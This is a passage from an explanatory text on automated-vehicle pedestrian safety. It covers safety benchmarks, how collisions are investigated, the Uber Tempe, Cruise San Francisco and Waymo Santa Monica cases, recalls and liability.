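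If 2% of the people out at night wear clothing that always causes the detector to miss them, and nobody in the recordings wore it, the true miss rate is at least 2%, twenty times the supposed limit. Another 3,000 encounters on the same streets would not reveal the error. The developer would do better to vary clothing, posture and lighting on a track, and to record in other districts and seasons.

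Road data can then test the argument long before there are enough collisions to count. If the 0.1% limit is right, a fleet that meets 100,000 people in its path at night should have no more than about 100 late detections. If engineers find 250, the claim is false, even if nobody was hit. To count late detections, they need lidar, thermal images or a fully labelled sample of recordings.

### Safe enough compared with whom?

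The same detector can be acceptable in one product and unacceptable in another. Pedestrian AEB that detects only half the people on dark roads still helps, provided it seldom brakes needlessly and doesn't make drivers less attentive. In a driverless car, there is no driver to brake for the people the detector misses. Developers and regulators have proposed several benchmarks to compare driverless cars against.

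Doing better than the average driver is the easiest standard to measure, because police reports and traffic counts already exist. Another argument for it comes from modelling by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which Waymo cites. In the modelling, deploying cars early, when they were slightly safer than human drivers, prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so a car could be safer than that average and still hit a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen.

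The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, requiring safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Nobody knows how many miles these people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Waymo instead uses a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, and compares the model's response with that of Waymo's software in the same conflict. The result depends on the reaction time and braking that the modellers assume.

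A rough calculation can still help compare Waymo's cars with careful drivers. Even at the upper end of its interval, Waymo's count of pedestrian injury crashes is less than a sixth of the benchmark, so it would be an improvement even on a driver six times as safe as the average one. A company whose cars were only 20% better than average would not have that margin, and should have to compare them with careful drivers explicitly.

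Under both standards, gains for some people can offset losses for others. Suppose human drivers in a city hit 90 adults and 10 children a year, and automated cars would hit 5 adults and 15 children. Total collisions would fall by 80%, but 50% more children would be hit. This system would fail a rule that no group may be worse off. A system that hit 15 adults and 5 children would pass, although children would still benefit less than adults. A higher miss rate for children than for adults is therefore a warning, but it does not by itself show that children are worse off than with human drivers.

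Applied rigidly, the rule could keep a system that would save many lives off the road, because the evidence will always be thin for some small group. A better version would let the cars operate where tests show no group at greater risk and keep them away from, for example, streets near schools when classes let out until the detector finds children reliably.

Road data can support the rule only for large groups. If a tenth of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark involved children, human drivers would have had about nine of them, and a fleet with four or fewer would have shown with 95% confidence that children were not worse off. If 1% involved wheelchair users, human drivers would have had about one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would then have a 39% chance of having none, so even a record with no such crashes would prove little. The developer therefore has to rely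 on staged encounters for wheelchair users.

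## Investigating a collision with a pedestrian

A crash rate measures how often a fleet hits people. To find out why a car hit someone, an investigator has to work through the records of that collision. This is usually easier with an automated car than an ordinary one, because an automated car logs its sensor measurements, and what its software did with them, many times a second. A car with only pedestrian AEB may keep a few seconds of speed and brake data and no images.

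### Seven questions and the records that answer them

The investigator follows the chain from image to brake, then looks at the human and at what the car did after the impact.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Could the person be seen? | Raw camera images and other sensor data; sightlines and light measured at the scene at the same hour; positions of parked vehicles |
| Did the software detect them? | Boxes and confidence scores for each image, and the threshold in use |
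| Did it track them? | The start and end of each track, with positions and estimated speeds |
| Did it classify them and predict their path correctly? | Every classification and predicted path, with times |
| Did the car brake? | Planned path, brake commands, any rule that delayed or limited braking, and the car's measured speed |
| Did the car warn a human in time? | Alert log, video of the driver, phone records, messages to and from remote staff and their delays |
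| What did the car do after the impact? | Collision sensor data, and video until the car has come to rest for good |

The investigator should answer all seven questions, even after finding a failure. For each failure, the investigator should also ask whether the car would still have hit the person if that step had worked. Often more than one repair would have prevented the collision.

Cars may not store detection boxes that scored below the threshold. If the raw images survive, engineers can recreate those boxes by running the same software on the images, so the company has to preserve the software version as well as the data. Investigators also need to check that the clocks on different computers agree. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car travels 2 m in a tenth of a second, so a small mismatch between two computers can make a late alert look timely.

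The company that built the system usually supplies the logs, so an investigator needs independent data to check them against. After the collision in Tempe described below, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from the control modules Volvo had built into the car, and the two matched.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

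On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software, a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, while an employee in the driver's seat supervised.

Radar detected the woman in good time, 5.6 s before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away. She appears in the forward-camera video only about 2 s before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. Dashcam footage is therefore poor evidence of what a driver could have seen.

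The failure came after detection. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
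| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time Uber's software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed or direction, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane throughout.

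Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software did not account for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, so the company could have known that the design was unsafe.

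The software detected the danger 1.2 s before impact, when the car was about 22 m from the woman, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, and 0.2 s before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

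Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking. Deceleration could rise by at most 5 m/s² per second, to a maximum of 7 m/s². If the car had begun braking 1.2 s before impact, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 km/h. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h.

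The Volvo's own pedestrian AEB might have prevented the collision, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the collision with the AEB on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17 of them, the car avoided her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the collision on a track with a standard XC90, which avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

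The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including nearly all of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the woman and respond. The design relied on the operator to brake during the second when the software withheld braking, but the car did not alert her when that second began.

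The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed the video from inside its cars. The findings about Uber are more useful to a developer than the probable cause, because people are very poor at watching for failures in a system that seldom fails.

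### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to analyse what happened next. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the other car was about one car length ahead, in the next lane, and that the robotaxi slowed slightly just before it hit her. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the collision.

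The worst errors came after the impact. The woman fell, leaving little more than her legs in the lidar's view, and the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic. The car drove forward about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 mph (12 km/h) with the woman underneath, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not detect this because of an error in the car's estimated location.

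If the software loses track of a person at the moment of contact, it should treat the person as still there and keep the car stopped until a human has checked. Pulling over is sensible after a side-swipe between two cars, but not when someone may be under the wheels. Staying put usually blocks a lane for a few minutes.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November. Cruise wrote, in a description NHTSA quotes, that a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The recall dealt with what a car does after a collision, and may not have made the cars any better at avoiding one. NHTSA's investigation was broader and covered how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians in general. The agency had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

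The company's disclosure was also incomplete. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department said, among other things, that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The law firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length and mentions that Cruise described the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. But Smith (2024), a legal scholar, objects that the law firm's report includes almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with General Motors, which was also the firm's client.

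A video that ended when the robotaxi first stopped would have shown it hitting a woman it could hardly have avoided and then braking. NHTSA now asks companies for video that continues until the car reaches a stable stop.

### Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

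The car stopped almost immediately after the impact. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Unlike the Cruise robotaxi, it did not move again until a human was involved.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and that the car slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 8 m/s² takes about 0.6 s and 3.2 m. The public evidence therefore suggests that the girl became visible late, rather than that the software missed her.

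The effect of a lower approach speed follows from the impact speed formula. If the car brakes equally hard over the same distance, braking removes the same amount from the square of its speed, here 17² − 6² = 253. The impact speed in mph is then

*v*ᵢ = √(*v*² − 253)

If *v*² is less than 253, the car stops before reaching her. This does not depend on how hard the car braked. The formula leaves out the distance the car covers between detection and braking, which Waymo has not published. The last column of the table is calculated with a 0.5 s delay, braking of 8 m/s², and the girl coming into view at the same distance each time.

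| Approach speed | Impact speed, no delay | Impact speed, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | no contact | no contact |
| 16 mph (26 km/h) | 2 mph | no contact |
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 6 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 12 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 19 mph | 23 mph |

Slowing by only 2 mph would probably have prevented the collision. The girl was also nearly clear of the car's path when it hit her, since she came from its left and the contact was near its right headlight. If she had 0.4 m left to run at 3 m/s, a car arriving 0.13 s later would have missed her without stopping. At the speed limit of 25 mph, the impact would have been far more dangerous.

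The car was within that limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact. The car could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating gently over the roughly 30 feet (9 m) before it braked, so it was not necessarily speeding in the zone. The car's log will show its speed at the boundary.

Waymo compared its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver and said that the human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child near a school*, noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. If the modelled driver brakes as hard as the car did, the two impact speeds imply that the human starts braking about a quarter of a second later. That delay is plausible, but the comparison also assumes that the human was driving at 17 mph. The same driver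 would have stopped in time from 12 mph, a speed that a careful person might well choose beside a line of cars dropping off children. The comparison is therefore evidence that Waymo's car reacted quickly, but not that its approach speed was right.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened an inquiry with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby. The inquiry also covers whether the car kept to speed limits and how it behaved after the impact. NHTSA's document describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas NTSB, which has reviewed video from the car and the school, describes a queue. Either way, the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and tall vehicles hid the pavement nearby, so its software had enough information to slow down before any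 child was visible.

NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had driven through a school zone, how the software detects groups of children, and what paths it had planned and predicted before the collision. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol have also reviewed the incident, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. By early December 2026, neither NHTSA nor NTSB had published a conclusion.

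### The three collisions compared

The Waymo column is provisional and relies partly on the company's account.

| | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco | Waymo, Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Visible for several seconds | Visible before impact, mostly hidden from the lidar after it | Hidden until she stepped out |
| Detection | 5.6 s before impact | Before impact | As soon as she began to emerge |
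| Tracking | Software discarded her movement history | Software lost her when she fell | No known failure |
| Classification and prediction | Never classified as a pedestrian; wrong path until 1.2 s before impact | Woman classified correctly; impact misclassified | No known failure after she appeared |
| Braking | No emergency braking | Slight slowing before impact | Hard braking, from 17 to under 6 mph |
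| Human backup | Distracted operator; alert 0.2 s before impact | No driver | No driver; remote worker helped afterwards |
| After impact | Operator braked 0.7 s later | Stopped, then dragged her 20 feet | Stopped almost immediately |
| Main failure | Prediction, braking rules and supervision | Response to the impact | Possibly too little caution near a school |

All three cars had lidar as well as cameras, and all three detected the person before hitting them. It is not certain that a better detector alone would have prevented any of these collisions. It might have helped in Tempe by keeping the classification stable, but retaining the woman's earlier positions regardless of how the software classified her would also have helped. Three collisions are far too few to show which failures are most common, and investigators of driver assistance crashes may find complete misses much more often.

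### From software correction to recall

A developer can often correct a fault within weeks. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's movement history after reclassifying it and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's AEB switched on. It also put two people in each car and added a chime that sounded when the driver looked away for several seconds.

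Uber could do this without a recall because it was changing its own test vehicles, which were still under development. For vehicles in service, US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA, even if it can send the correction to every car wirelessly. The recall creates a public record of the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy, so others can check whether the remedy worked.

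Until the remedy is ready, a fleet operator can restrict where and when its cars drive. According to NHTSA, Waymo stopped its cars from using freeways while it developed a fix for software that could send them into closed construction zones. In another recall, for cars that might enter floodwater, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but NHTSA still required it to describe the final remedy. After a collision near a school, a company could lower its cars' speed around schools the same day, without waiting to retrain its software.

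### Checking that the remedy works

The first check is to replay the recorded sensor data through the new software. Uber did this with its September 2018 version, which correctly classified the woman when she was 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original time of impact. The company said the car would have begun braking more than 4 s before that time. A version that failed this test would be unacceptable, but passing is weak evidence because the engineers knew the case when they changed the software. The replay also cannot show how she would have reacted to a car that slowed.

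Engineers should therefore test variations of each collision. For Tempe, they might change the walking speed, the lighting and the object the person is pushing, then stage some of the variations on a track. For Cruise, they could put a mannequin under each part of the car and check that the car stays still every time. They also need to test whether a fix causes new faults. Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing its cars at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which provides little evidence about false braking at 45 mph.

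The last check is how the cars behave in traffic, which can contradict the earlier checks. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off again too soon. Waymo told NHTSA that it had corrected the software on every affected car by 17 November 2025. In January 2026, Austin's school district reported further incidents, which the NTSB is investigating.

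On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether a remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The agency's count shows that the first correction did not eliminate the problem, but it can't be used to tell whether the correction helped. Suppose the cars passed 20 buses illegally in 10,000 encounters before a correction and 30 in 60,000 encounters after it. Most of the incidents came after the correction, yet the rate fell by three quarters. To judge a remedy, a regulator needs the number of encounters as well as the number of failures. If the old software failed in one encounter in 50, then by the 3/*n*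 rule the regulator would need 150 comparable encounters without a failure to conclude that the new version is better.

### Who is liable

An investigation into causes does not decide who must pay or face punishment. US law bars the use of NTSB's final reports in lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. Prosecutors in Arizona did not charge Uber over the death in Tempe, even though NTSB found that the company's failings contributed to it. The operator in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

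With driver assistance, an injured person or their family can sue both the driver and the carmaker, as Johna Story's daughter did after Story's death in Arizona in 2023. When nobody is driving, they are more likely to sue the companies that built and operate the car. They might argue that the companies were negligent, or that the design was defective because a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. In a case like the Santa Monica collision, the claimant could point out that a slightly lower speed would have avoided contact, while Waymo could point out that its car reacted faster than a human would have. A court would have to decide whether reacting quickly is enough if the car could have approached more slowly.

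In the Cruise collision, the hit-and-run driver caused the first impact and the robotaxi caused the dragging by pulling over, so a court might need medical evidence to determine which injuries each caused. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million NHTSA penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal investigators.
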